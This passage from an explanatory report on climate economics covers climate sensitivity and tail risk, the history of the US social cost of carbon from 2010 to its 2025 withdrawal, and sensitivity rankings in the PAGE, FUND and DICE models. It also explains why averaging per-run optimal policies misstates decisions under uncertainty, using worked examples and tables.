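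The narrowing is also consistent with Roe and Baker's formula. The 2007 range corresponds to values of f between 0.40 and 0.73, and the 2021 range to values between 0.52 and 0.70, so the uncertainty about f fell by almost half. If each range covers one standard deviation on either side of the middle, the chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C fell from about 8 percent to about 2 percent.

Scientists have challenged the new range from both sides. In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues reexamined the last ice age and lowered the best estimate to 2.9 °C, with a likely range of 2.4 to 3.5 °C. In 2025 James Hansen and colleagues argued for about 4.5 °C, because they think air pollution has hidden more of the past warming than the IPCC assumes. If damage is quadratic, raising the best estimate from 3 to 4.5 °C would multiply the estimated harm per tonne by 2.25.

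### What a narrower range is worth

A simple example shows why the value of this progress depends on the damage function. In the example, climate sensitivity has a lognormal distribution with a median of 3 °C, and damage depends only on the long-run warming from one doubling of CO2. The standard deviation of the logarithm starts at 0.4, which gives a likely range close to the 2007 range. Reducing it to 0.2 gives a likely range slightly narrower than the 2021 range.

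If damage rises with the nth power of warming, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

mean damage = (damage at 3 °C) × e^(n²σ²/2)

| | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely range, °C | 2.0–4.4 | 2.5–3.6 |
| Chance of more than 6 °C | 4% | 0.03% |
| Mean damage, quadratic (damage at 3 °C = 1) | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Mean damage, sixth power (damage at 3 °C = 1) | 17.8 | 2.05 |

Narrowing the range of climate sensitivity almost eliminates the chance of warming above 6 °C. This reduces mean damage by only 21 percent if damage rises with the square of warming, but by 88 percent if it rises with the sixth power. Under the wider range, warming above 6 °C accounts for 17 percent of mean damage with the quadratic curve and 75 percent with the sixth-power curve.

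The 88 percent is too high for a realistic model, because damage on a sixth-power curve soon exceeds world output. If damage at 3 °C is 3.1 percent of output, as in DICE-2023, it reaches 100 percent at 5.3 °C. With losses capped at 100 percent of output, mean damage falls from 17 to 6 percent of output, a drop of 63 percent. The cap makes the tail less important here, as it does in the dismal theorem.

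Full models give similar results when damage rises gently with warming. Hope's new climate inputs for PAGE09 lengthened the upper tail of climate sensitivity, the reverse of narrowing it, and raised the mean SCC by half. Part of that increase, though, came from faster warming and a slightly higher mean sensitivity.

Smith and colleagues ran DICE with 1,001 climates that already reflect the narrower range, with 90 percent of the sensitivities between 2 and 5 °C. The SCC still varied widely. At a discount rate of about 1.4 percent, the central estimate was $439 per tonne of CO2, with a 5–95 percent range of $237 to $934. The correlation between sensitivity and the SCC was 0.51 with Nordhaus's discounting and 0.74 with lower rates, so in a straight-line fit, sensitivity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the first case and a little over half in the second. The cooling effect of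 air pollution, which is also uncertain, correlated with the SCC about as strongly.

SCC estimates have not fallen overall as the range for climate sensitivity has narrowed. DICE-2023 gives roughly twice the SCC of the 2016 version. The two versions use nearly the same best estimate of sensitivity but different damage estimates and discounting.

### Where the tail risk went

Part of Weitzman's tail comes from the extra greenhouse gases that a warmer planet would release from its soils and permafrost. Scientists' definition of climate sensitivity leaves out most of these gases, and so does the IPCC's range. Adding 0.067 to f to account for them, as Weitzman did, would raise the top of the IPCC's 90 percent range from 5 °C to 6.9 °C. That is a large increase, but the result is still far below the 11.5 °C he got from the older studies.

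More of the remaining risk now lies in the damage function, and better estimates of climate sensitivity cannot settle which function is right. Weitzman complained that economists extrapolated from small warming to large warming with whatever curve they were used to. The formula in the 2007 version of DICE, for instance, leaves 47 percent of output at 20 °C of warming, though he thought that much warming would "effectively destroy planet Earth as we know it". Weitzman's later proposal, in which 6 °C destroys half of output, raises the SCC significantly, according to Cai.

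Tipping points can also cause large losses even if climate sensitivity is not extreme. Cai reports that adding five interacting tipping risks to a version of DICE raised the initial SCC nearly eightfold. The Greenland ice sheet could begin to disintegrate at a level of warming well inside the IPCC's likely range, so ruling out 8 °C does little to reduce that risk.

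## The official carbon cost in United States regulation

In 2010 the United States government used Roe and Baker's long-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity to put an official price on a tonne of CO2, called the social cost of carbon (SCC). An executive order requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs. To count lower emissions as a benefit, an agency multiplies the tonnes avoided by the SCC.

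Agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), but at first each chose its own. For one fuel-economy rule, the Department of Transportation used $2 per tonne of CO2 for damage inside the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published preliminary figures of $40 and $68. In 2009 the White House convened the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon to agree on common values, and its *Technical Support Document* (2010) explains how the group calculated them.

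### The procedure of 2010

The group ran the 2007 version of DICE, PAGE2002, and FUND. FUND, which Richard Tol began developing in the early 1990s, calculates damage separately for eight sectors, such as farming and health, in 16 regions. It also counts benefits of warming, such as lower heating bills and faster crop growth in air with more CO2, so its SCC can be negative.

The group gave all three models the same climate sensitivities, scenarios and discount rates, and otherwise left them as their developers had set them. It calibrated Roe and Baker's distribution of climate sensitivity to a median of 3 °C and a two-thirds chance of a value between 2 and 4.5 °C, and cut it off at 10 °C. The 95th percentile of the resulting distribution was 7.1 °C. Three other distributions fitted the IPCC's range equally well but had 95th percentiles between 5.2 and 6.0 °C. The group preferred Roe and Baker's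 because it follows from a theory of feedbacks and because its tail was closer to those in published studies.

Four of the five scenarios assume little or no new climate policy, and in the fifth, greenhouse gases stabilize at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of CO2. Emissions in 2100 range from 13 to 118 billion tonnes of CO2. The group considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided it had too little information. It weighted them equally instead, which amounts to a 20 percent probability for each in the pooled results.

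The central discount rate, 3 percent, is close to the after-tax return on safe government bonds. The group also used a rate of 5 percent, in case the climate beta is positive, and a rate of 2.5 percent, to allow for uncertain interest rates. Starting from 3 percent, Newell and Pizer's two models gave equivalent rates of 2.2 and 2.8 percent, and the group averaged these to get 2.5 percent.

Each model calculated damage through 2300 with and without extra emissions, then discounted the difference. Three models, five scenarios and three discount rates give 45 combinations, with 10,000 estimates for each. For each discount rate, the group pooled the 150,000 estimates and took their mean. It also took the 95th percentile of the estimates at the 3 percent discount rate. The table gives the SCC for a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020, in 2007 dollars, with two later revisions.

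| Year of estimate | Mean at 5% | Mean at 3% | Mean at 2.5% | 95th percentile at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 | 26 | 42 | 81 |
| 2013 | 12 | 43 | 64 | 128 |
| 2016 | 12 | 42 | 62 | 123 |

Suppose a regulation costs $400 million and avoids 10 million tonnes of CO2 in 2020, with no other benefits. With the 2010 values, its benefits are less than its costs at discount rates of 5 and 3 percent and barely exceed them at 2.5 percent. The group asked agencies to consider all four values, but it gave no rule for cases where they lead to different conclusions.

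Constant discount rates also removed the link between growth and discounting. In Nordhaus's runs with the Ramsey rule, faster growth lowered the SCC. When the working group ran DICE at a constant 3 percent, the SCC for 2010 was $36 in the scenario with the highest output in 2100 and $22 in the one with the lowest, even though emissions in 2100 were twice as high in the poorer world. Richer people had more to lose, and the discount rate no longer rose with growth to offset their larger losses.

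The fourth value, the 95th percentile, was a substitute for risk aversion, which a mean leaves out. It is a crude substitute, because it would stay the same even if every estimate in the worst 5 percent doubled.

### Same inputs, different spreads

At a 3 percent discount rate, the SCC for 2010 averaged $28 in DICE, $30 in PAGE and $6 in FUND, so including FUND lowered the central value from $29 to $21. The three models used the same climate sensitivity, scenarios and discount rates, so their differences came from the rest of the models, largely from their damage estimates.

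The models also differed in how widely their results varied. The next table shows this for the 2013 versions, using the scenario with the highest output and a discount rate of 2.5 percent. The figures are again for a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020, in 2007 dollars.

| Model | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 31 | 64 | 72 | 139 |
| PAGE | 11 | 58 | 129 | 515 |
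| FUND | −2 | 31 | 39 | 107 |

DICE and PAGE have similar medians, but PAGE's 95th percentile is nearly four times as high. One reason is that the group varied only climate sensitivity in DICE, while PAGE and FUND also drew many other inputs at random. DICE's range is therefore narrow because its other inputs were fixed, not because they were better known. DICE results make up a third of the pool. PAGE's long tail raises the mean considerably. Averaged over the five scenarios, PAGE supplied just over half of the $64 in the first table.

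### The revisions of 2013 and 2016

The *Technical Support Document* (Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, 2013) attributes the rise from $26 to $43 entirely to new versions of the three models. The discount rates, the scenarios, the climate sensitivities and the decision to count damage worldwide all stayed the same.

Only part of the rise came from new science. DICE was updated to match a newer climate model, so its upper ocean took up 12 percent of the carbon in the air each decade instead of 18.9 percent. PAGE09 used Hope's revised judgments about adaptation and abrupt losses. In FUND, a significant part of the increase came from limiting how much people could save on heating, since those savings could grow without bound in some runs of the old version.

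The old FUND also calculated some farm-damage coefficients by dividing one random draw by another, so the result could become extremely large when the second draw was close to zero. This flaw would never show up in a run that used best guesses instead of random draws. The new version draws the coefficients directly from distributions that keep them on the correct side of zero.

Minor corrections lowered the central value to $42 in 2015. That year the working group asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review its methods. Their interim report, *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016), supported drawing inputs at random because an SCC computed from average inputs may differ from the average SCC. The committee advised against a quick update based only on a revised climate parameter and asked the group to present uncertainty more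 clearly.

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2016) therefore kept the 2015 values. It added a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for each discount rate and a detailed account of the random inputs in PAGE and FUND. The group also put its full results online; it had previously supplied them only on request.

Some critics wanted much more. In testimony published by the Cato Institute, one complained that the group had adopted none of 140 sets of substantive comments and still used obsolete methods. He had a point about climate sensitivity, because the group kept its 2010 distribution even though the IPCC had lowered the bottom of its range in 2013. Using the same distribution in every model makes the models comparable, but an error in it biases all their results in the same direction.

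### Down to $7 and back to $51

In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its documents. The EPA kept the same three models and relied on no new science, but it counted only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. At 3 percent, the estimate for a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020 was about $7, compared with a previous central value of about $50 in similar dollars. Counting only domestic damage therefore accounts for the whole sevenfold cut at that rate. Discounting at 7 percent lowered the estimate further, to about $1.

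The 2010 working group estimated that the United States would bear 7 to 23 percent of worldwide damage and called such figures "highly speculative". The low end came from the FUND model, and the high end was the American share of world output. Neither estimate includes harm that reaches the United States from other countries, for example through migration or political instability.

The case for a domestic figure is that Americans bear the cost of American regulations. The group replied in 2010 that emissions cause harm everywhere and that no country can prevent climate change alone. If every government counted only damage at home, each would ignore most of the harm from its own emissions.

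President Biden brought the working group back in 2021, and it restored the worldwide value at $51, which Mondaq's *The social cost of greenhouse gas emissions is about to get much* describes as an interim figure. The $51 figure is the earlier $42 adjusted for inflation, so it reflects no new science and no new central discount rate.

### The EPA's $190

The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), published with a regulation on oil and gas operations, gave a new estimate of the social cost of carbon. The mean for a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020 was about $190 in 2020 dollars at a near-term discount rate of 2 percent, $120 at 2.5 percent, and $340 at 1.5 percent.

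The EPA took an equally weighted average of three damage estimates, according to its code repository, *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*. One comes from the Climate Impact Lab, a research group that estimates damage for areas smaller than countries. Another comes from GIVE, the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator, and the third from a statistical summary of published damage studies. At a 2 percent discount rate, all three gave between about $190 and $200. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three used the same discounting and the same projections of growth, population, emissions and climate.

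Rennert and colleagues (2022) built GIVE and ran it 10,000 times. Each run draws a path for population, output and emissions up to 2300, along with values for uncertain climate and damage inputs. The model covers farming, deaths from heat and cold, energy use and sea-level rise. It prices deaths using the value of a statistical life, adjusted for national income. Each run also has its own discount rates, which follow the Ramsey rule.

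At a near-term discount rate of 2 percent, deaths account for about $90 of GIVE's $185 mean and farming for about $84, so nearly the whole estimate depends on research in two areas. GIVE leaves out many other kinds of harm, such as the loss of species and violent conflict, so its 5–95 percent range of $44 to $413 doesn't reflect how much they would add.

GIVE also helps explain the rise from $51. At a near-term discount rate of 3 percent, its mean is $80, or 1.6 times the interim value. That increase comes from new evidence and methods, including the link between growth and discounting. Lowering the rate to 2 percent multiplies the SCC by another 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, the lower discount rate accounts for about two-thirds of the total increase. Both figures count harm worldwide, so geographic scope did not contribute to the rise.

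The 2 percent rate has reasonable support. It is the median recommendation of the experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues, and it is closer to the low interest rates of recent decades. But the rate reflects a choice about how to compare generations as well as the evidence, so calling the whole increase "updated science" would be misleading.

Outside experts reviewed the EPA's work before it became final. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper called the work "a huge advance" and wrote that it followed all the short-term recommendations of the National Academies. She had co-chaired the committee that wrote those recommendations, and two other committee members, Richard Newell and William Pizer, had helped to develop GIVE. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it makes the review less independent. The EPA also published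 its code, so critics can change an assumption and rerun the calculation themselves.

Moore and colleagues (2024) reached a higher figure in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon due to structural model variation and uncertainties*. They collected 1,823 SCC estimates from 147 studies and asked the researchers who wrote those studies which features a good model should have. With the most extreme values removed, the published estimates had a mean of $132 per tonne of CO2. The experts thought the published estimates were too low because the studies used high discount rates, left out some kinds of damage, and seldom tried certain model structures, such as ones in which warming permanently slows growth.

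Moore and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict the SCC from a study's assumptions, and used it to estimate what the literature would have shown if its assumptions had matched the experts' views. The mean rose to $283, with a 5–95 percent range of $32 to $874. This range is much wider than GIVE's because it includes disagreement about model structure and discounting. The mean depends on the judgment of people who publish SCC estimates, so it does not independently confirm the EPA's figure.

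### Withdrawal from 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group again. In May his acting regulatory chief, Jeffrey Clark (2025), told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government no longer maintains a uniform estimate and that they will need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

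When a statute requires a dollar value, agencies must follow White House guidance from 2003, which recommends discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. They must also count only domestic damage unless the law requires more. The EPA used the same approach after 2017 and got a low figure, so a new calculation would probably give a similar one.

Clark's main reason for dropping the SCC was uncertainty. He listed eight sources, including economic growth, population, technology and the discount rate, and argued that such uncertain dollar figures would mislead the public when agencies set them beside more concrete costs. A single figure of $190 could give a false impression of precision, but GIVE already draws random values for several items on his list, and a published range shows readers how much they matter.

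Leaving the value out amounts to setting it at zero, because avoided emissions then add nothing to a regulation's measured benefits. Zero is a poor summary of the model results. Even in FUND, the most optimistic of the three original models, the 5th percentile in the earlier table was −$2 and the mean was $39. The uncertainty in those runs was mostly about how large the damage is, not whether there is any.

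As of October 2026, no government-wide document appears to have replaced Clark's guidance, so the United States has no official SCC. The EPA has also been repealing the regulations that would have relied on one. In February it withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles (The National Law Review, *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). In September it repealed part of the 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to repeal the remaining federal greenhouse-gas requirements for them (The National Law Review, *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules*, 2026). The partial repeal takes effect on November 16, and public comment on the wider proposal closes on November 2.

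## Which uncertain inputs drive the spread of results

A published range such as GIVE's shows how uncertain the SCC is, but not which inputs cause the uncertainty. Modelers therefore estimate how much of the spread in results comes from each input. This can guide research, because a better estimate of an input that barely affects the result would do little to narrow the range.

### Three ways to divide the spread

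The simplest way to find which inputs drive the spread of results is to change one input at a time. The modeler starts from a base run, sets one input to a low value and then a high one, and records how much the result changes. A model with 31 uncertain inputs needs only 63 runs. But the method never changes two inputs together, so it can miss an interaction, which is an effect that one input has only at certain values of another.

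Suppose the SCC is $100 per tonne of CO2 if climate sensitivity is high and the damage curve is steep, and $10 otherwise. Each input is equally likely to be low or high, independently of the other. A modeler who starts with both inputs low finds that neither matters, because raising either one alone leaves the SCC at $10. A modeler who starts with both high finds that lowering either one cuts the SCC by $90. Those two effects add up to $180, even though the SCC can change by at most $90.

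Interactions also appear in real models. Hope measured the effects of eleven updates to PAGE by undoing them one at a time. Their separate effects add up to a 93 percent rise in the mean social cost of carbon, but together the updates lowered it by about 10 percent. Multiplying the effects gives a fall of 11 percent, so they mostly combined by multiplication.

Correlation and regression use random runs, in which all the inputs vary at once. A correlation measures how close the relationship between the result and one input is to a straight line. A regression estimates the effects of all the inputs together, and modelers make those effects comparable by measuring the inputs and the result in standard deviations. In the example, each input has a correlation of 0.58 with the SCC, so each explains 0.58 squared, or one-third, of the variance. Together the two inputs explain two-thirds, and their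 interaction accounts for the rest.

Some modelers correlate the ranks of inputs and results instead of their values, so that a single enormous result counts only as the highest. Rank correlation also works well when the relationship between input and result is curved, as long as the curve always rises or always falls.

The third method, variance decomposition, includes the interactions. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the result Y splits into

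Var(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + …, with V_i = Var(E[Y | X_i])

To find V_i, the modeler averages Y over all the other inputs at each value of X_i, then calculates the variance of those averages. V_ij is the extra variance from the interaction of two inputs. In the example, the average SCC is $10 when sensitivity is low and $55 when it is high. This difference accounts for a third of the variance, the damage curve for another third, and the interaction for the last.

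Estimating these averages from random draws takes a great many runs. In a study published in 2018, Nordhaus ran DICE on a grid of 3,125 combinations of inputs. The grid suits variance decomposition better than random draws do, because it pairs every value of an input with every combination of the others.

### Rankings from PAGE and FUND

In PAGE2002, Hope found that climate sensitivity had the largest correlation with the SCC, at 0.76. A linear fit on climate sensitivity alone would therefore explain 58 percent of the variance in the SCC. The next five inputs were the size of non-economic damage, the damage exponent, the time the planet takes to warm, the threshold for an abrupt loss, and the indirect cooling effect of sulfate pollution. Three of the top six are scientific and three are economic, which Hope took as a strong argument for models that combine the two fields.

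For PAGE09, Hope used a regression. The table shows how much the SCC changes when each input rises by one standard deviation.

| Input in PAGE09 | One standard deviation | Change in SCC, dollars per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Transient climate response | 0.4 °C | +67 |
| Pure rate of time preference | 0.4 points a year | −40 |
| Elasticity of marginal utility | 0.3 | −31 |
| Earth's response time | 11 years | +26 |
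| Random number that decides when an abrupt loss occurs | 0.28 | −18 |
| Indirect effect of sulfate pollution (higher means less cooling) | 0.16 watts per square meter | +17 |
| Exponent for non-economic damage | 0.3 | +16 |
| Size of non-economic damage | 0.2% of output | +13 |

If the transient response stays the same, a longer response time implies a higher climate sensitivity, and so more warming still to come. This can offset the reduction in the SCC that might be expected from slower warming.

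If the inputs are independent, the eight ranked inputs together explain only about 12 percent of the variance of the SCC, calculated by squaring their effects and adding them up. No other input adds more than a quarter of 1 percent. Most of the variance comes from rare, extreme runs. Leaving out the top 1 percent of runs cuts the standard deviation from $270 to $111, which removes 83 percent of the variance. A straight line cannot describe runs in which a little extra CO2 brings an abrupt loss forward by decades.

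Anthoff and Tol (2011), in *The Uncertainty about the Social Cost of Carbon*, ranked the inputs of FUND in a working paper that became a journal article in 2013. They used both correlation and regression, and the two methods gave the same top four:

- how steeply demand for cooling energy rises with warming
- climate sensitivity
- how steeply farm damage in China rises with warming
- the effect of cold on deaths from heart disease among people under 65 in Southeast Asia

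Several inputs for migration caused by rising seas ranked next. Anthoff and Tol concluded that cooling demand and migration deserved more research, because climate sensitivity and farming already received a good deal.

A highly ranked input accounts for less of the spread in FUND than in PAGE2002. FUND has more than 800 uncertain inputs, and none has a regression coefficient above about 0.1, so the top input explains only around 1 percent of the variance in a straight-line fit. The effects of some inputs also cancel out across regions. For example, an aging population leads to fewer deaths from cold in some places and more deaths from heat in others, so it matters to several regions but not to the world total.

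### Six models with the same three inputs

Rankings are easier to compare across models that vary the same inputs. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) varied productivity growth, population growth and climate sensitivity in DICE, FUND and four other models.

Each modeling team ran its model on a grid of five values for each of three inputs, or 125 combinations. Gillingham and colleagues fitted a simple curved surface to each model's results and drew a million random values from the surface, which is far quicker than running the model. The surfaces reproduced more than 99.5 percent of the variation in warming on the grid.

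They then widened the distribution of one input at a time. The table shows how much the standard deviation of each result rises, in percent, when the input's standard deviation rises by 1 percent, averaged over the models. All results are for 2100.

| Input | Warming | World output | Emissions | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 0.57 | 1.44 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| Climate sensitivity | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
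| Population growth | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Productivity growth matters most to the spread of results because it compounds. Its standard deviation is 1.12 percentage points a year, and growth that is one standard deviation higher for 90 years makes output about 2.7 times as large. Population growth has a standard deviation of 0.22 points, and the same exercise makes the population only 22 percent larger.

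The figures for damage are the least reliable. The distribution for productivity growth was wider than the grid, so the fitted surfaces extrapolated above the 83rd percentile. When Gillingham and colleagues checked the method against a million runs of the full FUND model, the standard deviation of damage was off by 44 percent, compared with an average error of 1.2 percent for the other results.

The study also compared the spread within models with the spread between them. For warming in 2100, the total standard deviation is 0.95 °C, while the standard deviation of the six models' averages is 0.26 °C. Differences between models therefore account for about 7 percent of the variance. Someone who ran each model once and took the differences between the results as the full uncertainty would understate the standard deviation by a factor of almost four.

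The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the exception. Only three of the models calculate it, and differences between their averages account for nearly two-thirds of the variance. The median SCC for 2020 is $18 per tonne of CO2 in DICE, $15 in WITCH and $2 in FUND. Much of this gap comes from the damage functions. Gillingham and colleagues did not vary damage within the models, because half of them have no damage function, so their results could reflect disagreement about damage only through differences between models.

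The small gap for warming is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because all six models start from a climate sensitivity close to 3 °C. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons led modelers to bring their baselines closer together.

### Why the rankings disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which result is examined. Faster productivity growth raises warming and damage, but it lowered the social cost of carbon (SCC) in Nordhaus's runs of DICE because it also raised the discount rate. This may be partly why, in the six-model study, the standard deviation is 130 percent of the mean for damage but only 55 percent for the SCC within models.

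The width of an input's distribution matters as much as the model's response to that input. In the six-model study, widening the distribution for productivity growth by half raised the variance of warming by about 65 percent, while doing the same for climate sensitivity raised it by about 43 percent. Widening a distribution by half raises that input's own contribution to the variance by 125 percent, so productivity growth accounts for roughly 52 percent of the variance and climate sensitivity for 34 percent. If the standard deviation of productivity growth were half as large, its contribution would fall to 13 percent of the original variance, and climate sensitivity would contribute more.

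That width comes from a survey in which 13 economists gave complete answers. A statistical method based on historical data gave similar results, but many inputs in other models have no comparable check. The United Nations' population projections imply a standard deviation of 0.10 points, less than half the study's. Demand for cooling energy ranks first in FUND partly because Anthoff and Tol gave it a wide distribution, since researchers know little about it. The range of estimates for climate sensitivity has narrowed since 2020, which would lower its rank in any of these models if nothing else changed.

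Discounting has the largest effect on the rankings for the SCC. In PAGE2002, Hope fixed the pure rate of time preference at 3 percent, so it could not appear in the ranking. In PAGE09, he drew time preference and the elasticity of marginal utility at random, and they ranked second and third. Nordhaus left both out of his study of DICE. Gillingham and colleagues report that when Anderson and colleagues (2014) varied all the uncertain inputs of DICE, the elasticity had the most influence.

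Even when the discount rate is fixed, its value affects how the other inputs rank, because it determines how much each year counts. The table shows how some ranks in FUND change with the pure rate of time preference when the elasticity is held at 1.5.

| Input in FUND | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness of cooling demand | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Climate sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Steepness of farm damage, China | 15 | 3 | 4 |
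| Migration from small island states to sub-Saharan Africa | 4 | 5 | 47 |
| Crop growth from extra CO2, Southeast Asia | 579 | 145 | 2 |

Migration matters more at low discount rates because the sea keeps rising for centuries. The benefit of extra CO2 to crops matters more at high discount rates because it comes early and then levels off.

Smith and colleagues found a similar reversal in DICE. With Nordhaus's discounting, the cooling effect of air pollution had a stronger correlation with the SCC than climate sensitivity did (0.64 compared with 0.51, ignoring signs), but at a discount rate of about 1.4 percent, climate sensitivity had the stronger correlation (0.74 compared with 0.60). The squares of these correlations can't be added as shares of the variance, because the two inputs are probably linked. If pollution has offset a lot of past warming, the climate must be more sensitive to match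 the temperature record.

A ranking of uncertain inputs meant to guide climate research can reasonably leave out the discounting parameters, because that research cannot settle them, but a ranking meant to explain why published SCC estimates differ has to include them. In FUND, changing only these parameters moves the mean SCC from slightly below zero to $771 per tonne of carbon, or about $210 per tonne of CO2.

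### Inputs that score zero

All three methods divide among the inputs only the uncertainty that the modeler included. PAGE09 uses single values for adaptation, which Hope treats as a policy choice, so adaptation does not appear in the ranking. Yet removing adaptation raises the mean SCC from $106 to $127 per tonne of CO2, and restoring the Stern Review's more optimistic adaptation assumptions lowers the mean to $83.

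A model can also lack an entire mechanism. Removing abrupt losses from PAGE09 lowers its mean SCC by a quarter, to $79 per tonne of CO2. FUND has hundreds of other inputs but does not include abrupt losses among its impacts, so that risk adds nothing to the spread of its results. PAGE has no separate input for cooling demand, which ranks first among FUND's inputs.

Leaving out one uncertainty can also distort the score of another. In the two-input example, if the modeler fixes the damage curve at its gentle value, the SCC is always $10 per tonne of CO2, and climate sensitivity scores zero even though it still varies. If the modeler fixes the curve at its steep value instead, climate sensitivity accounts for all of the variance.

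In the DICE runs by Ackerman and colleagues, a high climate sensitivity pushed consumption per person below its starting level only if the damage curve was steep. A modeler who kept the damage exponent at 2 would conclude that climate sensitivity has no effect on the risk of such a fall.

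## Averaging model runs versus deciding under uncertainty

Sensitivity rankings show which inputs make the SCC uncertain, but a government has to choose a policy before anyone resolves that uncertainty. Many modelers have handled this by drawing the uncertain inputs at random, finding the best policy for each draw, and averaging those policies. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, objected that this only averages the results of a sensitivity analysis. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, made the same point by noting that the modeler is uncertain, but the planner inside each run knows the climate sensitivity exactly and chooses emissions for a world without uncertainty.

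### Three ways to choose a policy

Let e_t be emissions in period t, T the temperature, s the unknown climate sensitivity, and p(s_i) the probability that s has the value s_i. If e_t*(s_i) is the best policy when s_i is known to be true, the averaging method gives

e_t = Σ p(s_i) × e_t*(s_i)

A planner who really is uncertain could instead choose one path of emissions, e_0, e_1, e_2 and so on, and keep to it in every possible world. The best such path maximizes expected welfare,

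Σ p(s_i) × [Σ β^t × u_t(e_t, T_t(s_i))]

where u_t is the welfare of period t and β is the discount factor. Economists call this an open-loop policy. An early example is *The optimal choice of climate change policy in the presence of uncertainty* (1999), which compared such a policy with one based on best guesses and found that uncertainty justified larger emission cuts.

A third planner chooses a rule instead of a path. The rule gives the best emissions for any temperature the world may reach and any information I the planner may have by then. It comes from the Bellman equation,

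V_t(T, I) = max over e of { u_t(e, T) + β × E[V_(t+1)(T′, I′)] }

Here V_t is the highest expected welfare attainable from period t onward, and T′ and I′ are next period's temperature and information. The computer usually solves the equation backward, starting with an assumed value for the final period, finding the best choice one period earlier for every possible T and I, and repeating this until it reaches the present. Models that work this way are called recursive.

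A small example shows how the three treatments differ. Suppose that cutting a share μ of emissions costs 5 × μ^2.6 percent of output, where the exponent is the one in DICE. The cut avoids damage of either 1 × μ or 9 × μ percent of output, with equal odds. A planner chooses a cut in each of two periods and learns the true damage after the first. Nothing else links the periods, and the planner cares only about the average result.

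| Treatment | Cut in period 1 | Cut in period 2 | Expected net benefit, % of one period's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best policies | 50% | 50% | 3.35 |
| One path fixed in advance | 55% | 55% | 3.39 |
| Rule that adapts | 55% | 20% or 79% | 3.96 |

If the damage were known to be 5 × μ, the best cut would also be 55 percent. Uncertainty therefore has no effect on the right choice in period 1, but averaging the model runs makes it look as if uncertainty lowers the best cut to 50 percent. The error arises because the cost of one more unit of cuts doesn't rise in a straight line. If the exponent in the cost curve were 2, it would, and averaging would give the right answer for period 1.

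The averaging method also makes the future look too good, because the planner in every run knows the damage from the start. The average net benefit across runs is 4.53 percent. Lemoine and Rudik note one proper use for that figure, which is calculating the value of learning the damage immediately. In the example, this would be worth 0.57 percent of output to a planner who would otherwise learn the damage after period 1.

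### Contradictory advice

The average policy can look both stronger and weaker than the policy chosen when the damage is known. In the example, average spending on cuts is 1.4 percent of output, compared with 1.1 percent when the damage is known to be 5 × μ. A reader would conclude from spending that uncertainty calls for a stronger policy, but from the rate of cuts that it calls for a weaker one. The two averages do not describe a single policy, since a 50 percent cut costs 0.8 percent of output, not 1.4 percent.

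Crost and Traeger found this kind of contradiction in a version of DICE with uncertain damage. They also found that averaging can reverse the apparent effect of uncertainty, so that it seems to justify a weaker policy when it justifies a stronger one, or the other way around. They report the contradiction in their abstract as a higher rate of cuts with lower spending, while Lemoine and Rudik describe it as a lower rate with higher spending. The second version fits DICE's cost curve better. Each further cut costs more than the last, so a higher average rate can't occur with a lower average share of output spent on cuts.

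The problem affects Nordhaus's 2016 runs, as he acknowledged, and the fat-tailed DICE runs by Ackerman and colleagues. It can also arise in Monte Carlo studies of spending against AI extinction risk. In Ackerman's worst cases, the planner eliminated emissions quickly because it knew the climate sensitivity and the damage curve from the start. This probably helps explain why the average outcome stayed so close to that of standard DICE. Crost and Traeger (2010), in *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, added that Ackerman's team had raised the expected values of the inputs as well as their spread, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of uncertainty.

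### Where averaging is correct

Random sampling is still a valid way to estimate an expected cost. PAGE's runs for the social cost of carbon (SCC) average the damage along a given emissions path, just as an insurer can average possible claims without knowing which ones will occur. Lemoine and Rudik list Hope's 2006 paper as an example of the averaging method, but the paper's main result is an SCC along a given path, so there are no policies to average.

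An expected cost should be calculated by averaging welfare instead of money, as Stern's team did. Suppose that a tonne of CO2 does $50 of harm in one model run and $500 in another, that the two runs are equally likely, and that consumption is 20 percent lower in the second. The plain average is $275. With an elasticity of marginal utility of 1.45, a dollar is worth 1.38 times as much in the poorer run, so the average rises to $371 in the dollars of the richer run.

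The SCC along a given path is also not necessarily the best carbon tax. The two are equal along the best open-loop path, but a government that follows another path or expects to change course must calculate the tax separately.

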